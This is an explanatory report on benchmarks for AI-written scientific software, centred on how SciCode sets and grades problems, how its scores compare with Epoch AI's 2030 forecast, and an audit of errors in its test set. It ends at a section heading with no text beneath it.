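# Benchmarks for AI that writes scientific software from natural-language descriptions: scores and forecasts of saturation

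## The task and the forecast

Benchmarks for scientific programming measure whether an AI model can turn a written description of a scientific calculation into a program that carries it out correctly. Research in physics, chemistry and biology relies on such programs, many of them scripts that scientists write for their own use and seldom publish. *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, extrapolates benchmark trends and forecasts that AI will be able to write complex scientific software from plain-language instructions by 2030. How much this forecast means depends on the benchmarks' tasks and how answers to them are graded.

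### Writing a function from a description

One problem in SciCode, a benchmark that scientists compiled in 2024, concerns a row of nanoparticles in laser light. Each particle sits in an optical trap that pulls it back to the centre like a spring, and light scattering between the particles couples them as if weaker springs ran from one to the next. The model must write code for the system's Hamiltonian, the matrix that describes how vibrations sit on each particle and hop between them. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, an audit of the benchmark, set out the formulas that the code has to follow:

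- the stiffness of the trap at particle *i*: $k_i = \alpha E_i^2 / w^2$, where α is the particle's polarisability, $E_i$ the strength of the field and *w* the width of the beam;
- the frequency at which the particle vibrates once its neighbours pull on it too: $\Omega_i = \sqrt{(k_i + \sum_j k_{ij})/m}$, where $k_{ij}$ is the coupling between two particles and *m* the mass;
- the strength with which a vibration hops from one particle to another: $g_{ij} = -k_{ij}/(2m\sqrt{\Omega_i \Omega_j})$.

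Deriving these three lines is harder than typing them into Python, which takes a few minutes. When Hu and colleagues withheld the expert-written background that explains the derivation, three strong models from 2026 produced Hamiltonians that contradicted one another. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the trap, GPT-5.5 left out the frequency shift that the neighbours cause, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled the stiffness.

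An invented example with two particles, $k_i = 1$, $k_{12} = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, shows how large such mistakes can be. The correct frequency is 1.049. The formula gives 0.316 without the trap stiffness, 1.449 with double the stiffness, and 1.000 without the shift. The last value is less than 5% off and would look fine on a plot. A program with any of these mistakes can run without an error message, so somebody has to check its numbers.

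Each test case gives the function an input and checks that its output meets a condition. Usually the output must agree with a reference result, the gold answer, to within a set tolerance, but the condition can also be a known physical fact. For example, *SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a problem on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and have lower energy when neighbours agree. In theory, a large square grid loses its magnetisation at about $kT/J = 2.269$, where *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *J* is the coupling between neighbours. The scientists who wrote the problem used this transition to check the code.

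### Scores, ceilings and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule, which researchers use to compare models or track progress. The usual score for scientific coding is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. Because the result of a single attempt depends partly on luck, Hu and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps between models.

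The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its code and grades the result. Changes to it can shift a score even when the model stays the same. Hu and colleagues ran every program under two versions of NumPy and SciPy, Python's standard numerical libraries, and accepted it if it passed under either. For each model, this rule added 7 to 9 passes out of 287 functions, or two to three percentage points. Those functions had failed only because the libraries had changed.

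Harnesses also differ in how much they let a model do. In the simplest arrangement, the model reads the description and writes its code without running it. An agent is a model that can run code, read the output and revise its work over many steps. On the Ising problem, an agent could run its simulation, detect that the grid loses its magnetisation at the wrong temperature, and look for the bug. Scores from the two arrangements are not directly comparable, even on identical tasks.

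A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that the benchmark no longer separates them. This attainable ceiling is the score a flawless solver would get, and it falls below 100% when some tasks reject correct answers. For example, one of SciCode's 65 test problems, on focusing a laser beam, has a description that doesn't determine a unique answer, and Hu and colleagues found no method that reproduces its gold answer. That problem alone caps an honest score on whole problems at 64 out of 65, or 98.5%.

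Nobody knows the exact ceiling of most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, at 5 to 10%, which would mean a ceiling of 90 to 95%. It also reports that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had run, which gives a rough lower bound on the ceiling. OpenAI's February 2026 audit pointed to a larger share of faulty problems. Without some estimate of the ceiling, readers can't tell whether scores have levelled off because models have stopped improving or because they have run out of valid problems to solve.

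### Implementing, repairing, rerunning, answering

Several well-known benchmarks resemble this task but measure something else. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can repair existing software. The model receives a codebase and a real issue from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. Epoch AI points out that almost all the problems in SWE-bench Verified are small issues whose fixes touch one or two files. The existing code has also settled the units, sign conventions and numerical method, which the model must choose for itself in the nanoparticle problem.

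CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a research paper's results using the paper's code repository. The difficulty is in getting the existing code to run again and finding the right results in its output. PaperBench supplies the paper without a repository, so the model has to write the code itself. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that CORE-Bench showed "steady progress" and PaperBench only early signs of it. Having the code probably explains a good part of the difference, though the comparison is loose because the benchmarks draw on different papers.

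GPQA is a science benchmark made up of PhD-level multiple-choice questions. A model can do well on it by recognising the right option or ruling out the wrong ones. Knowing that coupling shifts a particle's frequency might be enough to answer a question correctly, but to get credit in a coding benchmark, the model must also put the shift in the right place under the square root.

### What Epoch AI forecast

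Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, with a note that the conclusions are the authors' and not necessarily its own. The executive summary predicts that "AI will be able to implement complex scientific software from natural language". It also predicts that AI will help mathematicians formalise proof sketches and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. Epoch AI explains that all three examples come from existing benchmarks that show progress, "where simple extrapolation suggests they will be solved by 2030". It is therefore extrapolating benchmark scores and inferring the claim about software from them.

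The wording of the forecast varies. Epoch AI's web summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, published on 16 September 2025 under David Owen's name, makes the claim without qualification, beginning "By 2030". The claim is more cautious in the introduction to the full report, where benchmark progress "suggests" that AI will have the ability. It is narrowest in the chapter on software engineering, where AI will solve "difficult (but well-defined) scientific programming problems".

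These claims are quite different, because complex scientific software could mean a climate model that a team has maintained for decades, while a well-defined programming problem could mean the single Hamiltonian above. Benchmarks like SciCode provide evidence about the narrower claim. Epoch AI more or less concedes this in its own table of software tasks. The last row covers substantial open-ended engineering, such as building a new database from high-level requirements, and under evidence Epoch AI writes that arguably no benchmark thoroughly covers it.

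Epoch AI expects the trends to continue because of growth in computing power. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Epoch AI argues that once models begin to make progress on a task, further scaling tends to improve their scores predictably. To forecast the dates, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over calendar time and extended it, without using compute as a direct input.

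Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench in 2026 and RE-Bench, a set of hours-long research engineering tasks, in 2027. Both dates are well before 2030, so 2030 is the horizon of the whole report rather than a best guess for scientific coding. Neither the software chapter nor the appendix on method gives a score for "solved", so people could disagree about whether a given result counts.

### The evidence for the scientific-software claim

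The most direct support is one row in that table of software tasks. The task is to solve well-defined coding problems in scientific research and development from a natural-language description, and the evidence is that "SciCode, RE-Bench and similar benchmarks are steadily improving". Epoch AI adds that prominent engineers report using recent models as "language to code" assistants, citing the Wikipedia article on vibe coding. That supports the idea that people can program by describing what they want, but it has little to do with science.

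The row gives no score or date for SciCode, and neither do the key findings, which give dates only for SWE-bench and RE-Bench. Under the chapter's chart of scores and extrapolations, Epoch AI describes only SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and the bibliography lists the papers behind both but has no entry for SciCode. The text gives no sign of a curve fitted to SciCode scores. The 2027 date for "scientific coding and research engineering problems" is for RE-Bench.

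RE-Bench covers machine-learning engineering. Its tasks resemble take-home assessments for job candidates and take a person about eight hours. SciCode covers 16 subfields of the natural sciences, including condensed matter physics, optics, quantum chemistry and ecology, but not machine learning. Of the two, only SciCode tests whether a model can turn a physical description into the right equations.

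Progress on machine-learning tasks may not carry over to scientific software at the same speed. AI developers have a strong incentive to make their models good at AI engineering, because it is their own work. Tian and colleagues note that science has received less attention, partly because it lacks a commercial incentive. They also point out that the scripts behind their problems are rarely open source and often poorly annotated, so models have probably seen less such code in training than ordinary software. In addition, the nanoparticle errors were mistakes in physics, which more practice at speeding up training runs might not fix.

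However, both kinds of test evaluate the same general-purpose models, and scores in many fields have risen together as models have grown. A shared trend is therefore a reasonable guess, but it remains unconfirmed until someone fits a trend to the natural-science scores themselves, which are the scores Epoch AI's claim, as worded, is about.

### Epoch AI's own caveats

Epoch AI says its extrapolations could be too aggressive because benchmarks may not represent the abilities they are supposed to measure, or because models may overfit to them, scoring well on the test without a matching gain elsewhere. It is less worried about overfitting, arguing that developers overfitted to earlier benchmarks too, and that solving those still coincided with real gains in ability. This argument is fair for the broad direction of progress but is weaker support for forecasting a particular year, since even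 a modest overstatement of scores moves the date at which a curve levels off.

Representativeness is the more serious problem for scientific software. Epoch AI accepts that tasks in the agent benchmarks it discusses, including SWE-bench and RE-Bench, are more clearly defined, shorter and conceptually simpler than real engineering problems. Benchmark tasks must also be easy to verify, which excludes much research code, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Epoch AI also singles out reliability. If a human engineer still has to examine the code occasionally, that person's time becomes the bottleneck, however high the benchmark score.

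The forecast could also be too cautious. Epoch AI presents it as a minimum, based only on tasks where models already show progress. It says that ability could grow faster if compute is not the constraint or if AI begins to automate AI research.

Finally, Epoch AI declines to derive a date for general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Some tasks, such as proving a substantive new theorem without help, showed no measurable progress in 2025, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Existing benchmarks might also leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI. Epoch AI calls it "fundamentally uncertain" in which areas AI will have reached expert level by the time it solves the benchmarks that do show progress, and that uncertainty applies equally to scientific programming.

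## How SciCode sets and grades a problem

### Where the problems come from

Most of SciCode's problems began as scripts that scientists had written for their own research, many of which had already contributed to publications. Tian and colleagues list 18 of the paper's authors as data curators, most of them at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The nanoparticle problem, for instance, follows a 2020 paper whose first author is one of the 18. The curators looked for code that takes scientific knowledge to write: numerical methods, simulations, and calculations that turn raw data into physical quantities. A few problems involve rebuilding methods behind Nobel Prizes, such as density functional theory, which is used to calculate how electrons are arranged in molecules and solids.

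The benchmark has 80 main problems, and their subjects probably reflect who was on the team. There are 37 in physics, 14 in mathematics, 13 in materials science, and 8 each in chemistry and biology. Condensed matter physics alone has 13, while genetics has one and climate science has none. A SciCode score is therefore mainly evidence of how well a model does the kind of calculation that physicists do.

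Each main problem in SciCode is a complete research computation, which the curators divided into subproblems. Each subproblem requires one Python function and has its own tests. At least half of the main problems have no more than three subproblems, but the longest has 15. SciCode reserves 15 main problems, with 50 subproblems, for development and uses the other 65, with 288 subproblems, for testing. Princeton's HAL leaderboard mistakenly pairs the 65 test problems with all 338 subproblems. The development problems were published with their solution code. The UK AI Security Institute includes SciCode in its public evaluation suite but leaves out the development problems by default because they are easier on average and models may have seen the solutions in training.

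The curators checked each problem in three rounds. At least two scientists from the same field reviewed the question, the solution and the tests. A scientist from another field then read the question to check that it contained everything a solver needs, such as the values of constants. In the last round, the scientists studied the mistakes in solutions written by GPT-4 and changed tests that wrong code could have passed. They also simplified many problems, because even the best models of the time failed most of them. Two years later, Hu and colleagues still found errors in nearly all the test problems. Specialists may miss an unstated convention because they fill it in without noticing.

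### One problem from start to finish

Problem 33 in the test set concerns the Haldane model, which describes electrons hopping around a honeycomb lattice, the arrangement of carbon atoms in graphene. An electron hops to a neighbouring site with strength $t_1$ and to the next-nearest sites with strength $t_2$, and its wave picks up a phase φ on the longer hops. The parameter *m* raises the energy of every other site and lowers that of the rest. Depending on these values, the material is either an ordinary insulator or one that conducts along its edges. An integer called the Chern number is 0 for the ordinary insulator and +1 or −1 for the other kind.

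The main problem is to map the Chern number over a range of values of $m/t_2$ and φ. It has three subproblems:

- `calc_hamiltonian` returns the Hamiltonian, here a 2×2 matrix, for an electron with momentum $(k_x, k_y)$.
- `compute_chern_number` returns the Chern number for one choice of the parameters.
- `compute_chern_number_grid` repeats that calculation for *N* values of $m/t_2$ between −6 and 6 and *N* values of φ between −π and π.

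For each subproblem, the model receives a one- or two-sentence description and a function header, which fixes the function's name and inputs. A docstring below the header explains every input and output. The docstring for the Hamiltonian, for example, defines *a* as the length of one side of the hexagon. The prompt also lists the libraries the model may use and includes an instruction to write only the new function, without test code.

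If the harness supplies the optional background, the model also sees the equations. Those for the Hamiltonian come from the paper in which Haldane introduced the model in 1988, and amount to:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} d_0 + d_3 & d_1 - i\,d_2 \\ d_1 + i\,d_2 & d_0 - d_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$d_0 = 2t_2\cos\phi\,(\cos v_1 + \cos v_2 + \cos v_3), \qquad d_1 = t_1(\cos u_1 + \cos u_2 + \cos u_3)$$

$$d_2 = t_1(\sin u_1 + \sin u_2 + \sin u_3), \qquad d_3 = m - 2t_2\sin\phi\,(\sin v_1 + \sin v_2 + \sin v_3)$$

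Here $u_i = \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i$ and $v_i = \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{b}_i$, where $\mathbf{k}$ is the momentum $(k_x, k_y)$. The vectors $\mathbf{a}_i$ point to the three nearest neighbours and the vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ to next-nearest ones, and the background gives the coordinates of all six. A correct answer could look like this:

```python
def calc_hamiltonian(kx, ky, a, t1, t2, phi, m):
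    k = np.array([kx, ky])
    s = np.sqrt(3) / 2
    near = a * np.array([[0, 1], [s, -0.5], [-s, -0.5]])
    far = a * np.array([[2*s, 0], [-s, -1.5], [-s, 1.5]])
    d0 = 2 * t2 * np.cos(phi) * np.cos(far @ k).sum()
    d1 = t1 * np.cos(near @ k).sum()
    d2 = t1 * np.sin(near @ k).sum()
    d3 = m - 2 * t2 * np.sin(phi) * np.sin(far @ k).sum()
    hamiltonian = np.array([[d0 + d3, d1 - 1j*d2],
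                            [d1 + 1j*d2, d0 - d3]])
    return hamiltonian
```

The harness then runs the function on inputs that the curators chose. One test case sets $t_2$ to 0.3 and everything else to 1, for which the equations give

$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.534 & 1.677 - 0.220i \\ 1.677 + 0.220i & -0.578 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The test compares this matrix with the gold answer using NumPy's `allclose`. With its default settings, `allclose` accepts the matrix only if every entry *x* and its gold value *g* satisfy $|x - g| \le 10^{-8} + 10^{-5}|g|$. The top-left entry must therefore be right to within about 0.000005. A model that wrote a plus sign instead of the minus sign in $d_3$ would get 1.422 there and fail.

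The background for the Chern number describes a method from 2005. The code divides the space of possible momenta into small squares, calculates the phase that the electron's wavefunction gains around each one, adds up these phases, and divides the sum by 2π. A typical test in the last subproblem uses *N* = 40 and so requires 1,600 Chern numbers.

The curators also checked the finished map against known physics. When *m* is zero, the Chern number should be 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ. The whole map should resemble the one in Haldane's paper and should not depend on $t_1$.

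A subproblem counts as solved only if the function passes all its test cases, and the main problem counts as solved only if all three functions pass. The Institute's version runs the tests in an isolated container and stops any program that takes longer than five minutes.

### Whose functions the later steps run

The code for the Chern number has to call the Hamiltonian function from an earlier subproblem. Tian and colleagues either give the model gold solutions to the earlier subproblems or have it build on the functions it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Their standard setup uses the model's own functions and leaves out the background. They consider this setup the closest to how scientists would use a model.

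Suppose a model makes the sign error in $d_3$. If it has to build on its own Hamiltonian, the Chern numbers also have the wrong sign, and it fails all three subproblems. If it is given the gold Hamiltonian, it could still pass the other two. It fails the main problem either way. Main-problem results should usually be the same under both setups, because a main problem counts as solved only when every function passes its tests, and functions that pass mostly behave like the gold ones. Whether the model gets gold code therefore matters much more for subproblem scores than for main-problem scores.

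Some mistakes don't affect later steps. The $d_0$ term shifts both of the electron's energy levels by the same amount, which has no effect on the Chern number. A model that left out this term would fail the Hamiltonian step but could still pass every step after it.

Gold solutions may also help by showing the model which conventions the problem uses. When Tian and colleagues put gold code for earlier steps in the prompt, the three models they tried generally got more accurate as the number of steps grew. Accuracy fell beyond nine steps, possibly because the prompts were so long.

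Accounts of what harnesses do in practice are less consistent. The Institute explains that a solution may depend on the solutions before it, as in the standard setup. Hu and colleagues write that a step may call the gold functions of earlier steps, but also that an error in an early step affects every later one, which fits better with models running their own code. They add that the official setup skips some subproblems and inserts gold code for them. The standard setup therefore uses the model's own functions, with a few exceptions. Subproblem scores from two harnesses may not be comparable unless both follow this rule.

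### With and without the background

If the prompt gives the equations, coding the Hamiltonian is mostly careful transcription. Otherwise the model has to remember or derive them, and the prompt includes an instruction to start by writing out the relevant science as a comment. All ten models that Tian and colleagues tested did better with the scientific background. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 3 of the 65 main problems without it and 8 with it.

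The difference between the two settings is largely a measure of scientific knowledge. Hu and colleagues looked at 31 subproblems in their corrected version of the benchmark that at least two of three strong models failed without the background and passed with it. In one, the nanoparticle problem, the models couldn't reliably piece together a long derivation. In another, on light scattering off layers of electrons, the models got a single fact wrong. They used the light's original momentum as the change in momentum, but light that bounces straight back reverses its momentum, so the change is twice the original value.

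Other failures had less to do with missing knowledge. One problem requires a finite-element calculation, which solves an equation by dividing space into small pieces. Its description gives an unusual form of the equations, but all three models used the textbook form instead. The background helped only because it repeated the right equations where the model had to use them. In a molecular simulation, the models had the method right but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a time step twice.

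The background can also specify arbitrary conventions. The description of the Haldane Hamiltonian gives the lattice spacing but not the orientation of the honeycomb. If a model rotates the lattice by 90 degrees, its Hamiltonian still describes the same material, but the matrix will differ from the gold answer at most momenta. In such cases, the score without background partly measures whether the model guesses the curators' conventions.

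Harnesses differ in whether they give the model the background. The UK AI Security Institute's harness leaves it out by default, and EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, makes it optional. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that tests models for its own researchers, includes it, partly to give small models a better chance.

Tian and colleagues consider the setting without background more realistic, which seems right for a scientist who asks for a calculation outside their own specialty. But a physicist who wants a Haldane map probably has the paper open and can paste in the equations. Epoch AI's narrow claim about difficult but well-defined programming problems arguably fits the setting with background better, because the equations are much of what makes the problem well defined.

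### Two scores from the same answers

The same set of answers gives two scores, which can be far apart. Subproblem accuracy is the share of the 288 functions that pass, and main-problem accuracy is the share of the 65 computations in which every function passes. Epoch AI's chart of SciCode results uses subproblem accuracy, as measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. According to Hu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% on that company's leaderboard in July 2026. It scored 26% at Berkeley Lab, which reports main-problem accuracy. The two test harnesses may differ in other ways, but the difference in measures probably explains most of the gap.

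If each function passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, a main problem with *n* subproblems is solved with probability $p^n$. The test set has 288/65, or about 4.4, subproblems per main problem. Using that average for *n* gives:

| Subproblem accuracy | Expected main-problem accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 98% | 91% |

Steady progress on subproblems therefore produces slow gains on main problems at first, then very fast ones. Raising the subproblem score from 60% to 80% adds 27 points to the main-problem score, and raising it from 80% to 98% adds 54. Extrapolating one score could give quite a different forecast from extrapolating the other.

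Real models do better than the 10% in the first row because their failures tend to cluster in the same main problems. For example, a model might pass 24 of the 40 functions (60%) in a set of ten main problems with four subproblems each. If the 16 failures fall at random, it solves about one main problem. If they fill four main problems, it solves the other six. If every main problem contains at least one failure, it solves none.

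Failed steps are likely to cluster in the same problems. A wrong function can break the functions that call it, and a model that doesn't understand a topic will probably fail several steps on it. Sometimes the cause is trivial, such as a missing library. Every step of problem 80 imports a plotting library that was missing from one of the two software environments Hu and colleagues used, so the whole problem failed there regardless of what the model had written.

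Differences in length also raise the figure. If half the main problems had two subproblems and half had seven, the average would be 4.5. A model with a 60% success rate per function would solve 36% of the short problems and 3% of the long ones, or 19% overall. That is almost double the 10% in the table, even without any clustering.

Results from Hu and colleagues show both cases. On the original problems, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 58.2% of subproblems and solved 23.4% of main problems, where the formula predicts about 9%. Its 120 failed functions were concentrated in 49 main problems, an average of more than two per problem. On the corrected version, the model failed only five functions, each in a different main problem, so it passed 98.3% of subproblems and solved 92.2% of main problems, close to the 93% the formula predicts.

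### What a pass shows

A pass is good evidence that the function computes the intended quantity for the tested inputs, because incorrect code is very unlikely to match a matrix of complex numbers to five digits by chance. Checks against known physics, such as a published result or an exact theory, add some independent support because these are less likely to share any mistake the curator made in the gold answer.

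For other inputs, the evidence depends on how well the curators chose the tests. The test of the Hamiltonian described above sets $k_x$ and $k_y$ to the same value, so a function that mixed up the two directions would pass it. Hu and colleagues found worse gaps. In a problem on how a semiconductor absorbs light, the gold answers were all zero or so tiny that they fell within the tolerance, so a function that always returned zero would have passed. A test for a fibre laser checked that one curve sloped the right way but did not check the laser's output power. Such gaps seem to be uncommon, and most of the benchmark's errors instead cause it to reject correct code.

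The Haldane problem has an error of that kind. The Haldane model has two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, and the original question doesn't specify which one to use. A program that uses the other band fails even though its physics is correct. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence of good science than failing one is of bad science.

The tests also check only numerical output. When a model writes out the science as a comment before its code, nobody grades the comment, so a function can pass with a wrong explanation above it. Passing also doesn't show whether the model derived an equation or remembered it. A model may well have remembered the equations for the Haldane problem, since they have been in the literature since 1988 and Tian and colleagues print the question and its background in their paper.

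SciCode's curators have already made some of the scientific decisions. They chose the Haldane model, the quantity to calculate and the grid spacing, which they made very coarse so that the tests would run quickly. Near the boundary between the two kinds of insulator, a coarse grid can give the wrong Chern number. A researcher would have to notice this and rerun the calculation with a finer grid, but SciCode gives the spacing as an input to the function.

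## SciCode scores since 2024 and the errors found in the test

### Record scores

The record for main problems solved with the background rose from 8 in Tian and colleagues' 2024 paper to 17 in February 2026, and it was still 17 that summer. The table below lists the records for whole main problems. One row comes from SciCode's *Leaderboard*, an undated page on the benchmark's website that lists no models newer than autumn 2024. Its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches the 2024 paper's score without the background, so its other scores probably come from runs without the background too.

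| Date | Model | Main problems solved | Background | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 65 (4.6%) | No | Tian and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 5 of 65 (7.7%) | No | SciCode |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 65 (12.3%) | Yes | Tian and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 65 (16.9%) | Yes | Berkeley Lab |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 of 65 (24.6%) | Yes | Berkeley Lab |
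| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 of 65 (26.2%) | Yes | Berkeley Lab |
| June–July 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro | 17 of 64 (26.6%) | Yes | Hu and colleagues |

The rows from Berkeley Lab are the best evidence of a trend because one laboratory ran all three tests. But its individual results are erratic. At the high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 11 problems, five fewer than the older Claude Opus 4.5. The reasoning setting also makes a large difference. GPT-5 solved 5 problems without extended reasoning and 11 with it.

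SciCode scores from different laboratories can't be combined into one trend. The best result on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which covers models from 2025, is 9.2%. Its scores are multiples of 1/65, so they appear to count main problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 problems there and 9 at Berkeley Lab, which gives models the scientific background. Even within the Princeton results, o4-mini solved 6 problems in one harness for $1.74 and 4 in another for $165.90. Combining the two laboratories' results would show a jump in 2025 that wasn't caused by better models.

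Fewer dated scores are available for subproblem accuracy. The best source is the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The company includes the background in the prompt and counts functions that pass on the first attempt, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Hu and colleagues recorded the leaderboard's scores on 21 July 2026.

| Date | Model | Subproblem accuracy | Background | Run by |
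|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | No | SciCode's creators |
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 28.5% | No | SciCode's creators |
| February 2026 (release) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60% | Yes | Artificial Analysis |

The rise from 28.5% to 59% comes partly from better models and partly from the switch to prompts that include background, so it overstates the models' progress by an unknown amount.

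### The cluster near 60%

By July 2026 the leading scores had bunched together. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 scored 59%, behind Claude Fable 5, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 58%. The next nine leading entries scored between 53% and 56%. Each of the test's 288 functions is worth about a third of a percentage point, so a four-point difference is about 12 functions.

Some new models also scored little or no higher than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 56%. Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of public models but beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come out months earlier, by only one point on SciCode. Developers who started lower could still improve, as Meta did when Muse Spark rose from 52% to 58% between two versions.

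A ceiling in the test would produce this pattern, because models would catch up with the leaders and then stall with them. The same pattern could appear if the remaining problems were too hard for every current model. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Hu and colleagues examined the problems one by one.

### How the audit worked

Hu and colleagues published their audit in August 2026. For each of the 65 test problems, a specialist ran the reference solution against its own tests, rederived the quantities the tests check, and looked for ways a correct program could fail. To correct an error, the specialist changed the description, the gold answer or the test. A second specialist had to reproduce each error and try to refute the correction. The team redid any correction the second specialist couldn't confirm.

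One correction could lead to many others. In problem 13, on solving Maxwell's equations for electromagnetic fields, the gold answer gave one component of the field the wrong symmetry. Correcting it led the reviewers to audit the problem again and redesign the tests for six later subproblems.

The team logged every change and the reason for it. Before each release, a program checked that every logged change was in the new files and that every altered field had an entry in the log. The data, the harness and the log are public, so outsiders can check individual corrections.

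### What the reviewers found

Hu and colleagues counted 263 errors. One is that the laser-focusing problem has no unique answer. They dropped that problem, which left 64 main problems with 287 functions. Of the other 262 errors, 192 can cause a test to reject a correct answer, 8 let wrong answers pass, and 62 do neither. The 192 are in 155 functions across 58 of the 64 main problems.

| Type of error | Count | Example |
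|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | The description doesn't say which of two standard deviations to use |
| Wrong gold answer or formula | 33 | A minus sign in a rotation formula should be a plus |
| Dependence on random numbers or one exact procedure | 22 | A simulation must reproduce one particular random sequence |
| Test that separates right from wrong poorly | 14 | A symmetric input makes the calculation break down early |
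| Tolerance too tight | 13 | A test compares rounding errors |
| Description contradicts gold answer | 9 | A filter should exclude its boundary, but the gold answer includes it |
| Gold answer that cannot be reproduced | 9 | No standard method gives the stored values for a laser beam |
| Mismatch in inputs or outputs | 29 | The docstring promises pairs of numbers, but the test expects single ones |
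| Missing text or constant | 20 | Planck's constant appears as "times 10⁻³⁴" with no number in front |
| Broken cross-reference | 16 | A sentence ends "defined in ." |
| Simple mistake in a test | 12 | A parenthesis is in the wrong place |
| Typing or formatting error | 8 | "fcous" for "focus" |

Recognising the first seven types, which account for 177 errors, takes knowledge of physics or mathematics. For example, a reviewer has to rederive a rotation formula to notice a wrong sign in it, whereas a proofreader can spot a missing number. These seven types include 150 of the 192 errors that can cause correct answers to be rejected, which helps explain how the errors survived earlier reviews.

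Even trivial errors can make a model lose credit. Several descriptions give the electron's charge without its leading digits. A model might fill in the modern value, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, where the curators used 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A result proportional to the charge would then be off by 0.125%, more than 100 times the usual tolerance.

The Haldane problem had four errors. Its description didn't say which energy band to use, or which parameter belonged in the rows of the finished map and which in the columns. Its tests compared the Chern number as a decimal, so a program that correctly rounded it to a whole number could fail. They also required every cell of the map to match, even near the boundary between the two kinds of insulator, where equally valid methods differ on a coarse grid.

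Five sets of gold answers had become outdated without anyone making a mistake. They changed when the reviewers ran the original reference code with current software. With the new answers, all four models that the reviewers compared in detail went from failing to passing on four of the five functions. Hu and colleagues don't count these sets among the 262 errors.

The total number of errors depends partly on how the reviewers split up their own edits, because they identified 109 errors directly and recovered the other 153 by comparing the original files with the corrected ones. Experts then confirmed those 153. Some labels are also doubtful. A function that returns zero could pass the test on light absorption in a semiconductor, yet the test is listed among those that reject correct answers. Another error, a docstring that leaves out a required input, is listed as harmless, although according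 to the log it can make correct code fail. A few doubtful labels hardly matter, though, because more than half of the functions have errors that can reject correct code.

### Two correct answers that fail

Problem 74 asks for the QR factorisation of a matrix: writing it as the product of a matrix *Q*, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and a matrix *R* with only zeros below the diagonal. The Householder method does this with a series of reflections, each of which clears one column below the diagonal. In an invented example with a 2×2 matrix, a single reflection is enough:

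$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -5 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column has nothing below the diagonal to clear. Some programs stop here, while others apply one more reflection, which only reverses the signs of the last column of *Q* and the last diagonal entry of *R*:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -5 & -3 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

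Both factorisations are correct. SciCode's description didn't say which to return, but the test accepted only the version with the extra reflection. Hu and colleagues added the convention to the description. They could instead have changed the test to check that *Q* and *R* have the right form and multiply to give the original matrix, which would have accepted both answers. They made a similar change to the test for a problem on separating mixed signals, where the mathematics doesn't determine the order or sign of the recovered signals. The new test accepts any order and sign as long as each signal matches closely.

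A test can also reject a correct program if its tolerance is too small. Computers normally store a number to about 16 significant digits and round after each operation, so two correct programs can differ in the last few digits. For example, adding 0.1 a thousand times in a loop gives 99.9999999999986, while multiplying 0.1 by 1,000 gives 100, a relative difference of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A test in a problem on layers of electrons apparently allowed a relative difference of only 10⁻¹⁵. Unless something else loosened the comparison, it would reject one of these two results.

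A problem on the helium atom had a worse version of this error. Its test estimated second derivatives of the electrons' wavefunction numerically and checked how far they were from the exact ones. In one dimension, the estimate is

$$\frac{\psi(x+\delta) - 2\psi(x) + \psi(x-\delta)}{\delta^2},$$

where ψ is the wavefunction and δ a small step. Suppose ψ is near 1 and δ is 10⁻⁵. Rounding changes ψ by about 10⁻¹⁶, and dividing by δ² magnifies this to 10⁻⁶. The method's own error is only about 10⁻¹¹. The number that the test checked would then be almost pure rounding noise, which depends on the order in which a program does its arithmetic. A correct program would have to reproduce the noise of the reference solution to pass.

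### Twelve models on the corrected problems

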